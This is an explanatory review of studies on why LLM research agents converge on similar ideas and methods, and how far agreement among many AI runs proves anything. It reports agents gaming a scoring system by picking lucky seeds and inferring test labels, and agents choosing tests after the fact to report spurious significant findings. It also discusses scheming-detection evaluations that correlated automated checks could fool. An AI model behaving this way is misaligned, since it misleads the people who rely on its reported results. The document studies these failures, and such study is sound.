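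| | Greedy, normal | Greedy, similar ideas | Tree search, normal | Tree search, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that won a medal | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Attempts with a valid entry | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Elo rating | 1004 | 998 | 1017 | 982 |

About half of the drop in medals came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. Agents with the altered prompts kept trying to use the language model T5 and running out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. The rest of the drop amounts to losing a medal on less than one of the 22 tasks.

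The Elo ratings, which come from comparing agents' scores head to head, also suggest a modest effect. With normal prompts, the greedy agent would be expected to beat the same agent with altered prompts about 51% of the time, and the tree-search agent 55% of the time.

The altered prompts may have hurt the agents' results by taking away an easy fallback as well as reducing variety. Along with the encouragement to vary, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed an instruction to propose a very simple idea first and more complex ones later. They acknowledge that changing the prompt could have side effects.

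The experiment is still good evidence that variety protects against coding failures. It is weaker evidence that variety leads to better discoveries, or that agents would benefit from more variety than they normally have. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect the protection to matter less as models get better at coding, and think variety may then matter more for exploring possible solutions.

### More freedom, but the same kind of model

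Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, tested whether agents' methods become more varied as their instructions become looser. They wrote ten prompts, ranging from a nearly complete recipe to an instruction to "train a model which scores high," and ran each of four Claude models five times on each prompt, for 200 runs in total.

The agents had to predict which futures contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days. The researchers hid the contracts' names and the dates so that the agents could not rely on remembered market history. They scored each run by the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results in four later periods. The table shows the standard deviations of these scores for the first seven prompts, each of which left one more choice to the agent:

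| New choice left to the agent | Spread among runs of one model | Spread between models' averages | Variation explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features to use | 0.019 | 0.009 | 18% |
| Weights in a linear regression | 0.003 | 0.002 | 23% |
| Settings for a tree-based method | 0.018 | 0.028 | 71% |
| What the trees optimize | 0.012 | 0.013 | 47% |
| Type of prediction model | 0.010 | 0.010 | 51% |
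| Which targets to train on | 0.016 | 0.008 | 18% |
| Whether to combine models | 0.008 | 0.008 | 55% |

The spread among runs of one model did not rise steadily as prompts became looser. It was largest, at 0.028, for the loosest prompt, but Bencsik and colleagues attribute the largest spreads to a few very poor runs, not to more varied methods.

The choice of Claude model explained less than half of the variation on seven of the ten prompts. With four models and five runs each, chance alone would produce an average share of about 16% (3/19), so a share of 18% is not evidence of a difference between models. The models' median scores were further apart across the three loosest prompts (0.108 to 0.134) than on the strictest prompt (0.105 to 0.115), but the differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

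The agents chose similar methods. Across five prompts that left the type of model open, 99 of 100 runs used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. Boosted trees usually work well on data in tables, so this may have been a sensible choice. The agents also agreed on other optional steps. Only one of 20 trained on extra targets when that was allowed, and 19 of 20 combined several models when they had that option.

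The agents differed in how they checked their models, but some of that variety came from mistakes. Sonnet 5.5 set aside random days for testing in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 did so in five, and Fable 5.1 never did. Each target covers 20 trading days, so neighboring days have overlapping targets, and a random split leaks information from the training data into the test. Of the 28 runs that tested on random days, 26 overstated their score by more than 0.2, when typical scores were only a little above 0.1.

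#### How much eight agents add

In a separate set of experiments, agents also bet virtual money on their predictions. Eight Opus 5.5 agents could choose any method, yet their daily prediction scores had an average correlation of 0.81. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.81) ≈ 1.2

Six agents running on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a correlation of only 0.44 in the same experiment. The lower correlation could reflect noise rather than greater variety. Across experiments, Opus and Kimi agents correlated with each other at 0.61 to 0.65, close to the √(0.81 × 0.44), or about 0.60, expected if both had found the same underlying pattern and Kimi's results were noisier.

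The figure of 1.2 may also exaggerate how similar the agents' methods were. Some days are hard to predict with any method, so agents with quite different methods could still do well and badly on the same days.

#### Agents that people brought themselves

Bencsik and colleagues also studied 91 agents that people ran at hackathons and in a live tournament, using their own prompts and choice of model. These agents shared at least one mistake with those in the controlled experiments. The usual market patterns did not hold in the platform's practice year, and some agents responded by reversing their predictions. In the controlled experiments, 24 of 25 bets on reversed predictions lost money. In the first round of a New York hackathon, all five agents that reversed their predictions lost money, while the other six all made money.

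None of the 49 New York participants beat the platform's benchmark, which returned 94.6%. The median participant returned 33.0% and the best 75.6%. None of the agents in the controlled experiments beat their benchmark either, but the two sets of returns are not directly comparable because the events had different time limits. Betting decisions and missed rounds also affected returns in New York, so the wide range there is not evidence of varied methods.

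All these results come from one market history. The researchers run the platform and built the benchmark, and they describe their analyses as exploratory.

### Giving parallel agents different starting points

Anthropic tested a more direct way to keep agents apart. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the open alignment problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The agents worked in separate environments but shared findings and code. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

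In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague research direction, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. One agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to reweight the training data. The other team received no such directions.

Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and the researchers tracked the entropy across agents over time. Nine agents working in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six worked in the same family and the other three each worked in a different one, the entropy would be 1.4 bits. The team without directions quickly concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

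The agents with assigned directions reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. However, agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by picking lucky random seeds or working out test labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues tried two methods on other datasets, and one worked for both math and coding while the other worked only for math. When they tried one of the methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

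The team with directions may have done better partly because the directions contained hints from human researchers about what might work, and not only because of variety. Some of the difference could also be luck, since each condition had only one team of nine.

Copying through the agents' shared forum probably does not fully explain why the other team converged. In development tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and these ideas were also heavily skewed toward self-training. More sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Agents that worked from these ideas made much slower progress, partly because they committed to plans that sounded good but failed in practice.

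Seeing other agents' results can still reduce diversity further. Gao and Xiao's finance agents converged after they read exemplary reports. In one of the betting experiments, at least one agent copied the reversed predictions of the agent leading the practice rankings.

### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall, Markus Buehler and colleagues, reports the largest test so far. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models, for twelve weeks. The agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms, reviewed one another's work and wrote 936 studies. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware and budgets, while the agents did the coding and writing. Most experiments used open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

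#### Checking claims

The agents were good at checking numbers and code. Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims. Agents recalculated main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. In a journal that the agents ran, an agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each, including a program that looked up the answers it was supposed to work out.

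Agents that read only the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When one agent turned 276 reviewer criticisms into code and ran it on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%), so the reviewers' severity ratings only roughly predicted which criticisms would change the conclusion.

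Interpretation was also weak. Among 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Many agents ran on the same families of models and, as Maier notes, shared the same blind spots.

#### How new the studies were

Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' papers with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the papers on a ten-point scale without seeing who wrote them. The agents' papers scored about two points higher on rigor and on matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower on novelty and 0.30 points lower on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones overall.

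The measured novelty gap is small, but the true gap could be larger, because other studies have found that model judges overrate the novelty of model-written ideas.

The gap was much wider in continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' largest line of research, with 125 core studies, or about 13% of the total. The researchers compared these with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences:

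| | Conference papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves, without offering a solution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts" than people. That finding fits this comparison better than the one with preprints.

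Conferences select for new methods that beat existing ones, while the agent studies were not selected this way. But the selection would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole gap. If only 20% of the human submissions had contained something new, conferences would have had to accept those at 36 times the rate of the others for 90% of accepted papers to contain something new. The agents' incentives may explain more of the difference, because their community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones.

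Both comparisons measure novelty, not how widely the agents' studies were spread across topics. Counting the topics would also be weak evidence of what agents would choose to study, because people chose the topics and most experiments used small models.

The study offers some evidence about how agents explore once they have a topic. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of trying other approaches. They also rarely built long lines of research on one another's work, since chains of citations were no deeper than in a random baseline.

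## What causes the narrowness, and what widens the range?

The best-supported explanation is that models learn strong preferences from their training text, and later tuning makes them follow those preferences more often. Most of the evidence comes from metaphors, stories and one-word answers, so the explanation is less certain for research ideas and analysis plans. Sharing a prompt across runs and letting agents read one another's work are two other possible causes, and both have more evidence from research tasks.

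| Possible cause | How researchers tested it | Tested on research tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Common patterns in the training text | Examined models before tuning, then controlled what they saw next | No |
| Tuning toward approved answers | Compared saved versions of a model from each stage of tuning | No, apart from one remedy |
| Decoding that favors likely words | Raised the temperature or inserted random words | Only on general brainstorming |
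| The same prompt in every run | Gave runs different personas, backgrounds or directions | Yes |
| Agents reading each other's work | Showed agents reviews and top-rated reports | Yes |

### Preferences that exist before tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then tune the resulting base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If many writers compare time to a river, the base model could learn to favor that comparison before tuning.

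In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the cause of narrowness by controlling the data used to tune a model. They tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The tuned model still favored one comparison for each of four topics: time, nostalgia, doubt and language.

In separate runs, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each topic to the tuning data. When the metaphor was the one the model already favored, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When the metaphor used a food, such as "time is a sandwich," the model did not adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich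 metaphor after seeing it five to seven times. Large tuning sets contain millions of examples and could repeat an idea that often.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found similar evidence with a simpler task. The study gave a panel of 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree," to which 95% of the answers were "oak." Parikh then measured how likely several base models were to give each of the panel's top answers. The base models ranked the panel's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In the largest model with saved tuning stages, the first stage of tuning left the share of categories where this happened at 68% but shifted more of the probability to the favorite answers.

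These preferences don't simply follow how common a word is. The panel's favorite was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot," but it made up 4 of 828 answers when the models had to name a vegetable. What makes one answer the favorite is still unclear.

Tuning also seems able to turn an answer that the base model almost never gives into a favorite. When Parikh asked for any word, "serendipity" made up 46% of the panel's answers. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish each training stage, never gave it in 199 attempts. After the first stage of tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%.

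Nobody has run an equivalent test on analysis methods. Models may fit trend lines because regressions are common in textbooks and public code, but Parikh's results are a reason not to assume that the most common method in the training text becomes the default.

### How much variety tuning removes

Tuning usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to train it toward the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones.

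In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers of Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters were after each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, code, math, stories and contested questions. The table shows how the average embedding distance between answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

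| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came during fine-tuning, before the models were trained on preference data. Training toward highly rated answers therefore explains only part of the loss, though it mattered more for Instruct than for Think. Instruct's preference data also included pairs that a GPT model had judged, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

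Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in variety between Think and Instruct to their training data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. This is plausible, but Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss of variety is partly a recovery from Think's larger one. Switching off Think's written reasoning lowered its accuracy without restoring variety.

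Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On a test of basic Python programming, only 38% of the drop remained among correct answers alone, so most of what disappeared was errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained. Stories lost 63% of their variety, but a model judge chose them over the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

Developers can also produce very different amounts of variety from the same base model. In Parikh's comparison of two DeepSeek releases that share a base, the earlier one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later one did so in seven.

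None of these comparisons used research tasks. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) comes closest, since it uses reinforcement learning to train a "diverse mode" and tests it on research ideas as well as creative writing. Even if this training widens the range of ideas, that wouldn't show that tuning caused the narrowness.

### Reaching unlikely ideas with random words

A model may give some probability to a good idea but almost never produce it, because other words are more likely. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Luo, King and colleagues, illustrates this with Llama 2 and a request for book topics on 18th-century world history. The most likely first tokens all led to European subjects, mainly the Enlightenment. Tokens ranked between about 300th and 2,000th included "Asia" and "African." Another token in that range led to the Second Sino-Japanese War, a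 20th-century event, so unlikely tokens can also lead to wrong answers.

Their method, called recoding-decoding, pushes the model toward such tokens by adding random text before every sentence:

1. The software draws one of 2,000 common nouns and puts a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the user's prompt.
2. It adds the text written so far, followed by the first three letters of a random common word, such as "Pas."
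3. The model completes the sentence, for example with "Pasta and the silk road."
4. The software repeats these steps with a new noun and new letters.

A final pass corrects the grammar, which doubles the number of tokens.

Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 a thousand times for five interesting battlefields in world history. The model named 19 different battlefields with ordinary decoding, all in Europe and America, and 1,307 with recoding-decoding. The relevance score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. Across 50 brainstorming topics, relevance was 0.99 for three models and 0.94 for DeepSeek-3.

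This is good evidence that models can produce many answers they rarely give. It is weaker evidence that decoding causes the narrowness, because the method changes the text the model continues and not how it chooses tokens. Some of the variety also comes from the random nouns themselves.

The researchers measured relevance but not usefulness, which they think each user should judge. A relevant research idea can still be a bad one, so the effect of random words on the quality of ideas is unknown. Random words seem even riskier for analysis plans, where an unusual choice has to be statistically defensible.

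Raising the temperature is simpler, but many users can't do it. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models showed no change in the variety of their answers. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward.

### Giving each run a different starting point

One cause of the narrowness is that runs of one model all start from the same probabilities, whereas people bring different experiences to the same prompt. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish this problem from fixation, in which a person's or model's early ideas limit the later ones.

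One study compared 99 people with 99 sessions of GPT-4o. Each person or session proposed ten fitness products, and a model sorted the products by area of fitness, the need they served and the type of product. People and GPT-4o were equally fixated, adding about one new category per idea. But first ideas varied more between people than between GPT-4o sessions. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions.

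Deng and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each problem. To vary the starting points, they gave each session a persona drawn at random from a large public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. To reduce fixation, they had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and only then expand them. The table counts distinct combinations of the three labels among 830 ideas from each group:

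| Who proposed the ideas | Usual procedure | List and revise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without personas | 85 | 152 |
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | not reported | 240 |

In the full groups of 99, ordinary personas alone produced 208 combinations, the same number as people. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs produced 164, probably because their ideas are more alike. Ordinary personas also made each session more fixated, which is why adding the second remedy helped.

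The figure of 240 overstates the benefit of revising, because the usual procedure asked for one idea at a time while the revised one asked for all ten together. When the researchers used the revision prompt one idea at a time, it added less to the benefit of personas. They also didn't measure whether the more varied products were any good.

Newer models may need this help more. The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered only 4.2 categories. Raising GPT-4o's temperature did not close its diversity gap with people either.

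#### Personal background for research ideas

Researchers could get different starting points by describing their own work in the prompt. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) tested this by having Claude Haiku propose one research direction for each of 24 researchers. Some ideas still appeared in more than one direction. The directions also fit their intended researchers much better than they fit the others, so maximizing variety could give people projects they are poorly suited to carry out.

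Changing the papers in the prompt also varies the starting point, but Wang and colleagues found that this usually helps only when the model draws on several different sets of papers. Personas are riskier for analyses, because using them to instruct agents to look for support also changed the conclusions.

#### Planning directions before generating ideas

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026), the model first proposes five broad directions for a task, then generates 30 answers in each, for a total of 150. The method is "anchorless" because the prompt for each answer contains no earlier answers for the model to avoid.

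The researchers also tested a much simpler change, an added instruction to make the answer stand out from others that the same task might produce. They tried both methods on short stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects. The table shows the increase in mean pairwise cosine distance over the ordinary prompt:

| Model | Instruction to stand out | Planned directions and instruction | Best method using other runs' answers |
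|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The last column covers methods that generate one set of answers, show them to the model and ask for something different. For GPT-5.4, the best of these used 3.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt. Planned directions used 1.6 times as many, and the instruction alone used about 10% more.

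Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of quality on their automatic scores. The instruction alone raised quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the model. These scores are only rough guides to quality. The slogan score is higher for slogans that avoid phrases used in other slogans, so it measures something close to variety. Quality scores still rose when the researchers left out slogans, but they had no expert ratings.

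The method would be easy to use for research ideas, but the gains may not be the same. They were measured by embedding distance, not by the number of distinct ideas. The model also generates the five directions, so they may share its blind spots. The Anthropic team that benefited from different directions had human researchers help choose them.

Asking for unusual answers can also shift responses toward a few new answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the responses. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas in creative tasks more novel, but models from different companies still proposed similar solutions, mostly based on digital technology.

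### What happens when agents read each other's work

Gao and Xiao first had their 150 trading agents work in isolation, so the agents could not have copied their shared defaults from one another. In two later stages, the researchers tested the effects of receiving feedback and seeing other agents' work.

In the second stage, one Sonnet reviewer and one Opus reviewer scored each report and wrote detailed criticism, and the agent revised its analysis. In the third, every agent received the same five reports, those with the highest review scores, and could revise again. The table shows the interquartile range of the estimates after each stage, in percentage points a year:

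| Trend | Working alone | After peer review | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

#### Peer review changed analyses but not the spread

In response to peer review, 42% of the agents changed the name of their measure, 29% changed their statistical model, and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. The spread of estimates stayed almost the same because these changes went in different directions. On the efficiency question, 39% of agents moved toward the median estimate and 43% moved away from it.

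Each agent had received different criticism, so there was little reason for them all to move the same way. By contrast, the spread among human teams in the European futures study fell by 47% over four stages of feedback, with each stage contributing. This is only a rough comparison, because the questions and data were mostly different.

#### Top-rated reports led to imitation

After agents saw the top-rated reports, the spread among agents using the same measure often almost disappeared. It fell by 95% for autocorrelation, 97% for dollar volume and 99% for share volume. Gao and Xiao describe the overall effect as a drop of 80% to 99% "within converging measure families," where a family is a group of analyses using the same measure. That range excludes the families in which the spread grew.

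Many agents also changed their measure. Of the 87 that had measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio. For price impact, four of the five top-rated reports measured how far the price moved after individual trades, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio switched to that measure.

The volume question is the best evidence that agents were imitating the reports rather than weighing their arguments. Two of the top-rated reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 agents kept their original measure. If the arguments for one measure had been convincing, most agents should have moved toward it.

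The experiment had no group that revised a second time without seeing the reports, so some of the changes could have come from the extra revision. But the first revision produced no convergence, so the reports are the more likely cause.

#### Where the spread grew

The overall spread increased on two questions. On market efficiency, two of the top-rated reports used a version of the variance ratio that keeps its sign. Some agents copied that version, while others used the absolute value, which gives a very different trend. The spread among agents using the variance ratio rose from 1.45 to 5.51 percentage points. Part of this increase came from agents that had just switched to the measure. Among the 63 agents that had used it all along, the spread rose to 2.50, which was not a statistically significant increase.

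On volatility, 96% of agents adopted separate adjustments for 2020 and 2022, up from 1%. The adjustments had different effects depending on the statistical model. Agents that modeled volatility itself now found growth of about 0.2% a year, while those that modeled its logarithm found about 1.2%.

Reading other reports can also introduce new options. No agent measured volume by the number of trades at first, but 17 did after seeing a report that used this measure.

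### More vendors, or one explicit list?

Using models from several companies can widen the range of analyses when each model has a different default. At the rates seen in the trading experiment, three Codex agents would all choose the same measure of volume 92% of the time, compared with 11% for a group of one Sonnet, one Opus and one Codex agent.

Mixing models doesn't widen the range of methods when they share a default, as GPT-5.2 and both Claude models did with trend lines. Including some of OpenAI's older models would probably have added another method.

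Mixing models from different vendors looks less promising for ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* found that different model families shared the same concentration on combining existing work. The models in Parikh's study often shared their second choices as well as their first. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it chose mustard 91% of the time.

#### How an agent can list the options

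Gao and Xiao propose a more direct approach called agentic multiverse analysis. Many independent runs waste effort by repeating the same choices, so they have one agent write down the alternatives instead. For a published paper, the process works as follows:

1. An agent reproduces the paper's main result from its data and code.
2. A second agent lists the decisions in the analysis and the options for each. Every option must refer to a variable or file in the paper's materials.
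3. A third agent checks whether each option fits the research question, is statistically valid and adds something new. It also chooses the significance test before seeing any estimates.
4. A fourth agent writes a script that runs the selected combinations, and a fifth reviews the code.

Because these jobs are separate, no agent approves its own work. The code reviewers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. For example, one agent had labeled an invalid procedure as a randomization test.

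The listing agents proposed 1,857 options across ten papers. The screening agents rated 952 of them valid and 624 questionable, and rejected the rest. The median cost was $56 per paper, with about three hours of agent time.

For comparison, $56 would pay for about 18 typical first-stage runs in the trading experiment. If an option appeared in 5% of runs, there would be a 40% chance that none of the 18 included it. An agent that looks for alternatives may do better, but Gao and Xiao tested the listing agent on published papers, not on their trading questions, so it is unknown whether it would have proposed relative changes, the method that all 150 trading agents missed.

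#### Options that never reach the test

The system tests only some of the options it lists. The screening agent selects four to eight of the most important decisions and combines their valid options. It leaves most other decisions at a single default and adds some questionable options as extra checks. This keeps the number of analyses manageable, at 1,755 for all ten papers, but a poor choice of decisions could hide an important disagreement.

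An option that no agent proposes is never used. In one of the ten papers, the groups being compared were already on different trends before the change the paper studied. The original listing process led to a control for those trends in every specification, and only 10% of specifications supported the paper's conclusion. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process, it never proposed that control, and 46% supported the conclusion.

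Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, which would have caught this omission. A combined list would still lack any method that every model left out, and readers couldn't tell from the results that it was missing.

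## How much does agreement among many AI analyses prove?

Agreement among runs of one model shows that the model's answer is stable, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement among independent analysts. If 100 people measure a table with their own rulers and all get 120 centimeters, the table is probably about that long. If they all borrow one ruler with its first centimeter missing, they will agree just as closely and all be wrong. Runs of one model share their training, their prompt and usually their data, so they can easily share a mistake.

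### How many independent runs are 100 runs worth?

Suppose each run's error has two parts, one that all the runs share and one of its own. Averaging many runs shrinks the second part, because high and low errors cancel, but leaves the shared part as large as before. If r is the correlation between two runs' errors, the formula that reduced eight futures-predicting agents to about 1.2 gives the number of independent runs whose average would be equally precise:

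effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, 100 runs count as about 2. With r = 0.1, they count as about 9. Adding runs soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation between errors | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

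The formula assumes that all runs are equally accurate and that every pair of runs is equally correlated. It describes the average of the runs' estimates, so it is only a rough guide to a majority vote.

Estimating r is the hard part because it requires many questions with known answers. On a single question, the spread among runs reflects only the errors they don't share, so 100 nearly identical estimates could all be right or all be far off in the same direction. Even a well-measured r doesn't capture an error that is the same on every question. If a model always overestimates by three points, the correlation is unaffected, because it measures only how errors vary around their average.

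### Correlations that researchers have measured

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested how seven open-weight models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times with each of three prompts. On the items with an even mix of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, after allowing for the true label. Ten judgments therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that treated the judgments as independent produced 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers, and none of the 42 intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels.

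Agreement among different models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, or 2.16 in a calculation that did not assume every pair of models was equally correlated. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

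The majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model on this dataset but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. However, a user without the correct answers would not know which model was best. Kohli also included many sentence pairs that people disagree about and counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

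*RoPoLL* (2026) found similar average correlations, from 0.49 to 0.71, among 13 models that scored other models' answers. At those levels, no panel could provide more information than about two independent judges. All three papers studied short judgments. Measuring r for full data analyses is harder because researchers seldom know the true answer.

### A hypothetical safety evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model deceives users. It has 100 runs of an existing model each write 500 test conversations and count the new model's deceptive replies. Every run scores the replies the same way, by having another model check them for false statements. This method misses replies that mislead by leaving something out, which make up 60% of the deceptive replies, so the runs find a rate of about 4% when the true rate is 10%.

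A single run has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent gives an average of 4% with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 4.2%. Another 900 runs would narrow the interval to between 3.95% and 4.05%, still far from 10%. If the developer's rule is to release any model with a rate below 8%, every run will almost certainly support releasing this one.

The formula fits this case well if scoring methods are typically wrong by about six points in either direction. The correlation between runs is then 6² / (6² + 0.9²), or about 0.98, and 100 runs count as 1.02 independent runs. Varying the topics or wording of the conversations would not help, because the flaw is in the scoring. If people read 200 of the conversations closely, they would find about 20 deceptive replies, which would teach the developer more than the 900 extra runs.

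Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this problem could affect whole bodies of safety research. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, the risk is much higher than ten separate pieces of evidence would suggest. If agents also invent the measures that later studies try to improve, a flaw in one measure will carry over into all those studies.

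Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too, but they expect the problem to be worse for agents, which also share weights and training data. This is an argument about future research programs, not an experimental result, but the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured make it more plausible.

### When almost every run finds an effect

Runs can also agree that an effect exists because each searches the data until it finds one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment program. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months, and the program had no effect on any outcome. The prompt described a team that needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the agent to explore.

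| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Of those, opening warned that it fails or could be chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% |

When there is no effect to find, a valid test gives a significant result about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna's programs found significant effects in 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets with no effects, so the tests it chose were valid in themselves. The false findings came from choosing a test after seeing which ones looked good.

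The warnings make the result less serious for the two Claude models, but someone who collected only the p-values would miss them. GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant finding in every dataset where the program had an effect. Its significant findings are almost no evidence that an effect exists, because they are nearly as common without one. Ten runs on the same dataset could even agree on which outcome the program improved, since they would all pick up the same chance pattern.

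#### Replaying the agent

Researchers can't easily ask a person to forget a dataset and start again, but they can do this with an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset once and saves the code for the analysis it reports.
2. Software draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. A subsample is "favorable" if its p-value is at least as small as the original one.
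3. For each subsample, a fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and chooses its own analysis.
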